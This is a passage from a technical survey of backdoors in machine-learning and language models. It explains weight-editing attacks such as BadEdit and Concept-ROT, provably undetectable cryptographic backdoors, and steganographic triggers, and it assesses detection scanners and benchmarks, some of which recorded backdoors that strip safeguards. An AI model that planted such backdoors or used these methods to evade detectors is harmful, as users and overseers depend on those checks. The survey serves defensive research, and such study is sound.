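Poisoning adds a backdoor by training a model on chosen examples. Someone who has a model's file can add one without training, by calculating which weights to change, and then publish the altered copy. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) warn in *Position* that anyone can upload or download such models without verification.

The handcrafted backdoors in the comparison by Bober-Irizar and colleagues were of this kind, and they disappeared after one pass of fine-tuning. Newer attacks on language models use methods from model editing, which researchers developed to correct a model's facts without retraining it.

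### A layer as a store of keys and values

A language model is a stack of blocks, each containing a small two-layer network that model editing treats as a lookup table. The network's first layer turns the text so far into a list of numbers called the key. The second layer multiplies the key by a weight matrix W to produce another list, the value, which influences what the model writes next. For example, after "The capital of France is", the key represents "capital of France" and the value makes "Paris" likely.

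Reese and colleagues describe ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) as the first technique for changing one of these entries. It runs several texts about a fact through the model to find the fact's key, k\*. It then searches for a value, v\*, that makes the model give a different answer. After that, a formula gives the new weights directly. In simplified form, the edited layer's output for any key k is:

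W′k = Wk + c(k) · (v\* − Wk\*)

c(k) measures how far k points in the direction of k\*. It is 1 for k\* itself, so the layer outputs v\*, and 0 for a key at right angles to k\*, so the output stays the same. Real keys overlap a little, so the full formula is also designed to preserve the values of keys the model uses often.

To plant a backdoor, an attacker makes the trigger the key and the bad behaviour the value.

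### BadEdit

*BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) adapted the technique for this purpose. A trigger is harder to edit in than a fact because it can appear in any sentence, and the surrounding words change its key. BadEdit therefore calculates a separate key and value from each of 15 example sentences. It also uses the same sentences without the trigger to preserve the model's normal answers.

They tested it on two language models, GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (six billion). The table shows attack success rates before and after further training on clean data. The clean data was the task's whole training set for each of the first two tasks, and a general set of instructions for the other two.

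| Task | GPT-2-XL, edited | After clean training | GPT-J, edited | After clean training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89.3% |
| Sorting news by topic | 99.95% | 99.9% | 100% | 85.1% |
| Stating a person's first language | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.97% | 99.9% |
| Giving an opinion on a topic | 96.4% | 82.5% | 96.9% | 84.4% |

The edit took two minutes for GPT-2-XL and just over six for GPT-J. Ordinary poisoning of GPT-2-XL with the same 15 examples succeeded only 73.65% of the time on film reviews. Using all 67,349 training examples raised the success rate above 99%, but took over two hours and damaged the model's other abilities. Its share of exactly correct answers on an unrelated question-answering test fell from 44.5% to 31.6%, while the edited model scored 44.3%.

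Some of the tests give weaker evidence that the edit preserves accuracy. Without examples in the prompt, the original GPT-2-XL judged only 57.8% of film reviews correctly, and guessing would give about 50%, so the edited model's identical score is weak evidence. With examples in the prompt, accuracy was 86.12% before the edit and 86.08% after, which is better evidence. Both models are also small and old by current standards.

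To use BadEdit, an attacker needs a copy of the finished model and a way to get people to use the altered version, so its 15 examples are not comparable with the 250 documents in the pretraining experiments.

Li and colleagues point out that defences cannot find BadEdit by searching for poisoned training data, because the victim's data contain no poison. This argument does not apply to detectors that examine the finished model. If the defender has the public original, subtracting its weights from the finished model's should reveal a distinctive change. BadEdit changed about 2% of GPT-2-XL's weights, all in three layers. Its formula limits the rank of each layer's change to 30, one for each key, whereas a matrix of that size can have a rank of up to 1,600. A defender could look for this pattern, but harmless adapters also make low-rank changes, so finding one would not prove that the model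 has a backdoor.

### Concepts as triggers

The key can represent an idea instead of a particular word. *Concept-ROT* (Grimes, Christiani and colleagues, 2025) combined model editing with representation engineering, which looks for directions in a model's activations that correspond to ideas. If texts about computer science share such a direction, an attacker can use it as the key, and the backdoor then responds to the subject, whatever words the user chooses. The behaviour can also be more complex than a fixed answer. One of the paper's backdoors removed the model's safeguards.

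Using a common subject as the trigger would make trigger inversion harder, because there is no single phrase to recover. But a common subject is easier to come across by accident than a rare word, so a tester who sent harmful requests on many subjects might discover the backdoor.

In the TrojAI report, Reese and colleagues describe the weight-editing methods ROME, BadEdit and Concept-ROT, and Concept-ROT's four developers all worked on the programme's test teams. But the report gives no sign that any scored round included edited models. The organisers fine-tuned the models for every language-model round, so TrojAI's scores don't show how well its detectors would find an edited backdoor.

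*TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents can edit backdoors into vision-language models without any training. In the paper's experiments, an agent inspecting the weights flagged every backdoored model and raised no false alarms.

### What "undetectable" means

Experiments like these can only show that a backdoor evades the detectors they tested. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* whether an attacker could prove that no practical detector would ever work.

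Their example is a bank that pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company returns an accurate classifier but keeps a secret backdoor key. With the key, it can reverse the decision on any application by making a tiny change, such as altering the last digits of the amount requested. It could then sell this service to applicants.

Goldwasser and colleagues call the backdoor undetectable if the classifier is computationally indistinguishable from one that the company trained honestly. "Computationally indistinguishable" is a term from cryptography. Suppose one file contains truly random bits and another contains bits that an encryption program generated from a secret 256-bit key. In principle, someone could tell the files apart by trying all 2^256 keys to see which file one of them produces. But no computer could finish that search, and if the program is secure, no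 faster method does noticeably better than guessing.

For models, imagine a detector A that outputs 1 when it suspects a backdoor. Its advantage is:

|P(A outputs 1 for a backdoored model) − P(A outputs 1 for a clean model)|

The two kinds of model are computationally indistinguishable if this advantage is negligible for every detector that runs in polynomial time. A polynomial-time detector's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the security parameter n, which sets the size of the problem. An advantage is negligible if it eventually shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n. In a benchmark of such models, every practical detector, including any not yet invented, would have an AUROC of about 50%.

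### A backdoor that checks a signature

The first construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. In a signature scheme, the owner of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature, even after seeing many signed messages.

The attacker treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. In a loan application, the signature could go into the least important digits. The attacker adds a signature checker that runs alongside the classifier and changes its answer if the signature is valid. Almost every input has an invalid signature, so the classifier answers it normally.

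Goldwasser and colleagues proved that nobody without the secret key can feasibly find even one input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ. MNTD's queries and ordinary accuracy tests would therefore not detect the backdoor. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same unproven assumption.

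The result holds even if the defender can read the network's code. The logic-gate backdoors described earlier contain their trigger pattern, so someone who understood the added operations could reconstruct it. A signature checker contains only the public key, which doesn't help anyone produce a signature. Seeing the backdoor in use doesn't help either, because a signature on one loan application is not valid for another, whereas a road-sign sticker works for anyone who copies it.

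However, a defender who reads the code could notice the checker. The theorem guarantees only that the defender cannot find an input that activates it. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the checker, although they showed that a neural network with only four layers can perform the check. As with other architectural backdoors, comparing the network with a trusted reference would reveal the addition.

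Fine-tuning may not remove a backdoor. "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" also proves that any network can be rewritten, with one extra layer, so that it computes the same function but gradient descent never changes it. The rewritten network is redundant enough that changing any single weight doesn't affect the output, so the gradient for every weight is zero. A user would probably become suspicious of a model that couldn't learn anything, but an attacker could presumably avoid this by protecting only the checker.

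### A backdoor hidden from someone who reads the weights

The second construction gives a much stronger guarantee for a much narrower class of models. It uses random Fourier features, a method for training a network with one hidden layer. The computer draws the first layer's weights at random and never changes them. Training adjusts only the output weights, wᵢ. The classifier's answer for an input x is:

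sign( Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) )

Each gᵢ is a list of random weights, bᵢ is a random shift, and the sign of the total decides between two labels.

The attacker draws the gᵢ from a different distribution, which looks random but has a hidden pattern along one secret direction. Because of this pattern, adding the backdoor key to any input changes every gᵢ · x by approximately a whole number plus a half. A cosine repeats after each whole turn and changes sign after half a turn, so all the features change sign together. Here is an example with three features:

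| Feature | Turns before | Cosine before | Change from the key | Cosine after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 3.5 | −0.81 |
| 2 | 0.30 | −0.31 | −1.5 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.5 | −0.59 |

Whatever the output weights are, the total also changes sign, and the classifier gives the opposite label.

Telling the patterned weights from truly random ones would require solving a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors. Other researchers had shown that this problem is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), such as estimating the shortest distance between two points in a lattice. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that these lattice problems are infeasible even for quantum computers, as the designers of many post-quantum encryption systems do. They also give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of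 ReLUs, a common activation function, based on the assumed difficulty of finding a faint pattern in random data.

If the assumptions hold, no practical analysis of the weights can find the backdoor, even if the defender also sees the architecture, the training data and the random numbers. The company only has to tamper with the random numbers, so it can still run the agreed training program on the agreed data. A cryptographic proof that it ran the program correctly would help the bank only if the proof also covered the source of those numbers. The bank could supply them itself, but producing such a proof takes much more computing than the training alone. This approach also wouldn't work if the bank was paying for the company's expertise and had no training program of its own to specify.

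This backdoor is easier to copy than the signature version. An attacker activates it by adding the same key to any input, so someone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract the original from the changed version to get the key.

### Why this doesn't cover every large network

Goldwasser and colleagues write that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions. Their theorems support only the narrower conclusion that no practical detector can catch every backdoor. The theorems don't show that an attacker can hide a backdoor in the weights of any network.

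The signature backdoor works in any classifier, but it isn't proved to be hidden from someone who reads the network. The random-feature backdoor is proved to be hidden from such a reader, but it relies on a first layer that stays random. Developers of large networks normally start with random weights and then train all the layers, which could destroy the secret pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues call the construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor can survive gradient descent.

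The guarantees also describe what happens as the security parameter grows, so they don't show that a backdoor in a network of a particular size would escape detection. They also don't apply to backdoors made in other ways. The paper suggests that data poisoning probably does not produce undetectable backdoors, because existing statistical methods can find traces of it.

### Obfuscated networks and language models

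*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and Karbasi, 2024) extended the theory to networks that the supplier has obfuscated. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it still works but is very hard to understand. The paper uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, nobody can feasibly tell which one an obfuscated version came from.

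Goldwasser and colleagues had warned that this guarantee alone is not enough to hide a backdoor, because a clean network and a backdoored one give different outputs for some inputs. Kalavasis and colleagues developed a method that keeps the backdoor undetectable even when the defender has the obfuscated network's weights and architecture.

A supplier might have an honest reason to obfuscate a network, such as protecting trade secrets. But the guarantee matters only if buyers accept obfuscated networks, and they can refuse them if most suppliers deliver readable ones. Obfuscation this strong has also been far too slow for programs the size of a large language model.

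Kalavasis and colleagues also define undetectable backdoors for language models and extend their attack to these models. Language models need a different kind of trigger, because ordinary text does not allow imperceptible changes to a few digits. The extension assumes that suitable steganographic functions exist, which hide a message inside innocent-looking content. A prompt could then carry the trigger in its choice of words and still read naturally. The result is theoretical and depends on its assumptions, and it does not show that any language model in use has such a backdoor.

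### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to make a backdoor harmless without detecting it. The 2022 paper suggests adding random noise to several copies of each input and averaging the model's answers. If the trigger changes the input much less than the noise does, the averaged answer will be almost the same with or without the trigger. But more noise makes the model less accurate, and an attacker who knows how much noise the defender will add can design a trigger that still works.

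*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes another weakness of averaging, which works only if the model answers correctly for most inputs near the one in question. An attacker can corrupt the model's answers on all of those inputs without noticeably reducing its overall accuracy. The paper proposes running the model on ordinary, randomly chosen inputs instead, and working out the answer from those results. It compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

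Their first example is a program that adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. The defender can add x and y correctly without knowing which inputs the program gets wrong. They pick a random number u, use the program to calculate x + u and y − u, and then use it again to add the results. With n = 100, the sum 20 + 30 might become 77 + 73, which is 150, or 50 modulo 100. All three steps are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³). If the defender repeats this 101 times with different random numbers and takes the most common answer, the chance of an error is about 1%.

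The same idea works for a machine-learning model if the correct answers follow a suitable rule. Suppose a model estimates the value of scrap metal, and the true value is £5 for each kilogram of copper plus £2 for each kilogram of tin. An attacker has made the model undervalue a load with 30 kilograms of copper and 40 of tin. The defender asks about two smaller loads that add up to it, one with 12 kilograms of copper and 31 of tin, and the other with 18 of copper and 9 of tin. The model values them at £122 and £108, so the original load is worth £230.

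Each query the method uses looks, on its own, like an ordinary random input. A backdoor that affected many such inputs would lower the model's accuracy, which the defender can measure. The defender also needs no access to the weights or code, so hiding a backdoor cryptographically does not protect it.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that versions of this method work when the correct answers are close to a linear function or a polynomial. These versions repair one answer at a time, so the defender must query the model several times for each answer. Another version produces a complete clean model when the correct answers follow certain simple yes-or-no rules, including rules that depend on only a few features or that a shallow decision tree can express. Each version is meant to give results that are accurate on average and essentially the same whether or not the supplied model had a backdoor,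 but it does not guarantee the correct answer for every input.

The main limitation is that the defender has to know something about the structure of the correct answers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no such method can work for every kind of data. If the answers have no useful structure, cleaning the supplied model takes as much effort as learning the task from scratch, so the defender might as well train their own model.

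They present their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could one day work for real models. The approach still lacks a suitable rule for photographs and ordinary language. The value of a load of metal can be calculated from the values of two smaller loads, but nobody knows how to work out what one road sign means from a model's answers about other, randomly chosen signs.

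## Do newer benchmarks and scanners cover these routes?

Newer benchmarks include more attacks, more tasks and larger models than the 2022 challenge. But most of their backdoors still come from training on poisoned data, so the benchmarks provide little evidence about whether scanners can detect backdoors in the architecture, the compiler or the quantized version.

### BackdoorBench

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 backdoor attacks against 32 defences, using four types of network, four datasets and five levels of poisoning, for a total of 11,492 attack-defence pairings. In 12 of the attacks, the attacker only changes the training data. In seven, the attacker controls the training and can adjust the trigger and the weights together. The paper lists the remaining attack in both categories.

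The triggers vary much more than in the 2022 challenge. Some are visible patches, some are faint patterns over the whole image, and some differ from one image to the next. BackdoorBench can therefore show whether a defence works for only one kind of trigger. None of its attacks alters the computation graph, so it cannot test whether a defence would detect such a change. Childress and colleagues write that it includes a few tests of "gating" operations in the architecture, but Wu and colleagues' list has none. The attack closest to another route is CTRL, one of the encoder attacks that DECREE missed. BackdoorBench lists it as ordinary data poisoning.

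The selection rules may partly explain the gap. Wu and colleagues left out methods that were hard to reproduce, including some that depend on third-party algorithms. A compiler attack needs a particular compiler version, so a rule like this would tend to exclude it.

BackdoorBench marks only two of the 32 defences, one of them Neural Cleanse, as methods a buyer could use to check whether a model has a backdoor. Most of the others filter training data, repair a network or catch triggered inputs.

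### BackdoorLLM

*BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) covers more routes. It tests eight attacks on six language models in over 200 experiments. Five attacks fine-tune the model on poisoned data. Of the other three, one edits the model's weights (BadEdit), one steers its activations, and one puts corrupted worked examples into the prompt.

BadEdit did much worse on newer models. On GPT-2, the trigger produced the attacker's label for 98.6% to 100% of film reviews and news stories. On the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, it did so for 57.0% to 71.1%, and the model gave that label to 31.7% to 48.1% of inputs even without the trigger. Li and colleagues think larger models have too much redundancy for a small edit to control. But they kept the original settings, including the choice of layers to edit, so an attacker who tuned the edit for Llama might do better.

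The steering attack adds a vector to the activations, as the architectural backdoors in language models do. Its effect depended heavily on the form of the prompt. One form raised a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2's compliance with harmful requests from 25.2% to 98.5% under steering, while with another, compliance fell from 28.3% to 25.4%. The experiments did not test whether a scanner would detect the operations that add the vector.

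The third attack leaves the model file unchanged, so a scanner would find nothing in it. Corrupted examples in the prompt teach the model to add a false step to its reasoning when the trigger appears. More capable models were more vulnerable. On school mathematics problems, the attack produced the exact answer the attacker wanted 8.6% of the time with the smallest Llama 2 and 84.4% with the largest Llama 3.

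BackdoorLLM also includes seven defences, but Li and colleagues tested them only against data poisoning because they found no public defences for the other attacks. One defence, CleanGen, cut the average success rate of a backdoor that makes the model refuse requests from 84.1% to 0.1%. Backdoors that remove a model's safeguards were much harder to stop. They still worked 42.2% of the time against CleanGen and 83.0% to 85.7% of the time against five other defences.

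Those five defences probably had no effect. The defence table gives a rate of 96.1% for these backdoors without any defence, but its figures are identical to the paper's results for a different task, judging sentiment. The paper's main results put the rate without any defence at 84.2%. One of the five defences was quantization, which the benchmark tests only as a way to remove backdoors, so it doesn't cover backdoors that quantization activates.

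### TRODO: looking for blind spots in image classifiers

TRODO, a scanner for image classifiers from Mirzaei and colleagues, tests how easily a classifier can be made confident that a meaningless image belongs to a known class. The defender distorts some images until they no longer resemble the training data, records the classifier's highest class probability for each, and then adjusts the pixels slightly to raise that probability. A large average increase suggests a backdoor, because poisoning tends to leave "blind spots" where the network is wrongly confident.

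The scanner works without being given the trigger or the target label. Its accuracy was 79.4% without any of the classifier's training data and 90.7% with a few clean samples. Its threat model covers poisoned data and manipulated training. A logic-gate backdoor should leave no blind spots of this kind, because it has no effect on images without the trigger.

### BAIT: searching for the response

Trigger inversion is difficult for language models because there are so many possible phrases. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 3 × 10²² possible five-token sequences. A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts avoided this problem in TrojAI's language-model rounds by searching for the attacker's response instead of the trigger. Reese and colleagues describe the method, called BAIT.

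Suppose a backdoor makes a model write "Visit our new shop". Training on that sentence strengthens the link between each word and the next, even when the trigger is absent. BAIT adds "Visit" after many ordinary prompts and checks which next token has the highest average probability. If "our" is far more probable than any other token, BAIT adds it and repeats the check. It tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word and flags the model if any resulting sequence scores above 0.9.

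The team tested BAIT on 125 models, about half of them backdoored. TrojAI supplied 12, the team fine-tuned 110 and made the other three through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. BAIT's average AUROC was 98%, compared with 61% for five search methods adapted from other uses. BAIT also scored 100% in both versions of TrojAI's language-model round. But all the backdoors came from fine-tuning, and all had fixed responses, which BAIT requires.

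### Microsoft's scanner: extracting the poisoned examples

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner from Microsoft that recovers the trigger itself. The scanner uses language models' tendency to memorise training data. The defender gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned examples, including the trigger.

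The scanner collects 510 such outputs using different sampling settings and extracts the fragments that recur most often. For each candidate trigger x, it then computes:

L(x) = average over prompts of [γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · divergence]

A low score suggests that the candidate is a trigger. The attention term measures how strongly the prompt's tokens attend to the candidate. It is low for a real trigger because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. Entropy measures how unpredictable the output is, and it falls when the trigger forces a fixed answer. The divergence term is low when the candidate makes the model's usual answer unlikely. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each term. The scanner then tests whether any of the ten lowest-scoring candidates changes the model's behaviour.

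Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, two of them from Hugging Face, and 13 clean ones. It caught 36 of the 41 models with a fixed response and five of the six that write insecure code when triggered, and it raised no false alarms. The scanner often needs to find only part of a trigger. In one very small model, a single token of the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

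The claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the attacker's goal is only partly true. For insecure code, the scanner's last step counts security flaws, so the defender must already have thought to look for them. Other behaviours might need a different test.

The same paper compares the scanner with BAIT and with ICLScan, which checks how easily examples in a prompt can teach the model a dummy backdoor. On 12 versions of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, the detection rates were 100% for the new scanner, 92.3% for BAIT and 33.3% for ICLScan. BAIT's total may include an extra model, since 92.3% matches 12 out of 13 but no count out of 12. BAIT did not finish within 24 hours on another group of models, because its running time grows with the size of the vocabulary. Its other detection rates were lower than its developers' results would suggest, but Bullwinkel and colleagues were testing a rival method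 on models they had mostly made themselves.

### Comparing activations with a clean model

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) compares the suspect model with a second model. The defender takes a public model they assume is clean and trains a copy of it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not its backdoor.

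The defender then runs both models on new prompts. For a prompt x, one version of the score is:

score(x) = sum over layers of [1 − cosine similarity of the two models' activations]

A high score means the suspect model is doing something the copy did not learn. Prompts related to the trigger can also score highly, which gives the defender a clue even if no prompt contains the trigger.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested eight models with backdoors and others with different hidden behaviours, such as political censorship. They ranked 518 groups of prompts by score and measured how near the top the relevant groups came, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The result was 0.78 for a backdoor that responds to extreme enthusiasm for Harry Potter, compared with 0.18 for a random ranking. For a backdoor that responds to a rare string, it was 0.40, compared with 0.17. One would expect a lower result for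 a rare string because it has few related prompts.

The method ranks prompts, and the defender has to decide what the top ones mean. The test also somewhat favoured the method, because the researchers deliberately included some groups of prompts related to the triggers. They argue that any large collection of ordinary prompts would contain similar groups, which is more plausible for a trigger such as Harry Potter than for a random string.

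### How the test models got their backdoors

| Benchmark or scanner | Size of the test | How the backdoors got in | Other routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI | 19,264 models, about half backdoored | Almost all by poisoned data or rewards | None known to have been scored |
| BackdoorBench | 20 attacks, 11,492 pairings | Poisoned data or control of training | One encoder attack, listed as data poisoning |
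| BackdoorLLM | 8 attacks, over 200 experiments | Five by fine-tuning, three by other means | Weight edits, steering and prompts, with no defence tested |
| TRODO | Eight attacks, plus TrojAI models | Poisoned data or control of training | None |
| BAIT | 125 models, about half backdoored | Fine-tuning | None |
| Microsoft's scanner | 47 backdoored and 13 clean models | Fine-tuning | None |
| Activation matching | 8 backdoored models, plus other hidden behaviours | Fine-tuning, including on poisoned preference data | None |

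None of these tests includes backdoors added by a compiler, activated by quantization or planted through poisoned pretraining documents. Yan, Mo and colleagues make a more modest improvement in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*. They vary the training that plants the backdoors when they test detectors, because high accuracy on standard benchmarks may not carry over to real cases.

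Childress and colleagues want existing benchmarks to add compiled models and altered architectures. They also propose labelling the malicious part of each graph so that researchers can check whether a repair removed all of it. Labelling enough graphs would be a lot of work.

### Would the scanners' signals exist for other backdoors?

Without such tests, the likely performance of the three language-model scanners on other routes has to be inferred from how the attacks work.

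A backdoor in the computation graph would probably escape BAIT, Microsoft's scanner and activation matching. In HiddenLayer's Phi-3 demonstration, added operations produce the attacker's sentence rather than learned weights, so BAIT would have no learned sentence to complete and Microsoft's scanner would have no poisoned examples to extract. Activation matching works only if prompts similar to the trigger also have some effect, but a logic-gate backdoor responds only to the exact trigger. The same reasoning applies to a backdoor that a compiler adds. A compiled program may also hide the attention weights and activations that two of the scanners read.

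Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code, which malware scanners look for, from poisoned weights, which the new scanner looks for. An architectural backdoor could evade both kinds of scanner, because it can consist of ordinary arithmetic and leave the weights unchanged.

If quantization activates the backdoor, the result should depend on whether the defender scans before or after quantization. At full precision the trigger does nothing, so it should not cause the drop in entropy. The model might still reproduce some of the attacker's training examples, which would be worth testing. After quantization, BAIT should be able to find a backdoor with a fixed response because it needs only the model's output probabilities. Some of Microsoft's test models used QLoRA, which fine-tunes an adapter on a quantized model, but quantization did not activate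 their backdoors.

Activation matching has a different problem with attacks that need no trigger. A quantized model that inserts a brand into ordinary answers would also do so on the defender's training prompts. The copy would learn to insert the brand too, so the difference between the models would disappear.

An encoder produces no text, so BAIT and Microsoft's scanner cannot examine it directly. Activation matching might work on encoders if the test images included something close to the trigger, but its developers tested only language models.

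Backdoors from pretraining may be harder to extract than those from fine-tuning. Microsoft's scanner uses formatting markers from chat data, while the poisoned pretraining documents are a tiny share of a huge collection of web text. Two of the scanners would also miss the backdoor that produces gibberish, because Microsoft's scanner looks for low-entropy text and BAIT looks for a fixed sentence. Even fine-tuned models may not leak their training examples. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of memorisation in one of theirs.

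Weight edits might also leave little for these scanners to detect. BadEdit involves no ordinary training, so the model may not memorise the attacker's example sentences. BAIT has no sequence to follow when the response is a single word. Activation matching is more likely to work, because the edit changes the activations when the trigger is present, but it still needs a prompt close enough to the trigger to reveal the change.

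### TrojAI's verdict and advice

BAIT and Microsoft's scanner can often find backdoors with fixed responses, so Reese and colleagues are too pessimistic when they conclude that large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". They argue that the number of possible inputs is enormous and that a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. Their conclusion is more convincing for backdoors with open-ended triggers and responses, where the scanners have less to search for. Microsoft also says that its scanner works best on fixed responses and should be one part of a wider defence.

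The TrojAI report recommends that organisations set up a dedicated team or certification body to test models before critical use. It also advises them to source data carefully, check a model's provenance, filter inputs and outputs, and combine these measures with ordinary cybersecurity and continuous monitoring.

Provenance checks can expose an altered architecture, and tests of the deployed version of a model can reveal behaviour that quantization or fine-tuning activates. Monitoring can catch some harmful actions no matter how the backdoor got in.
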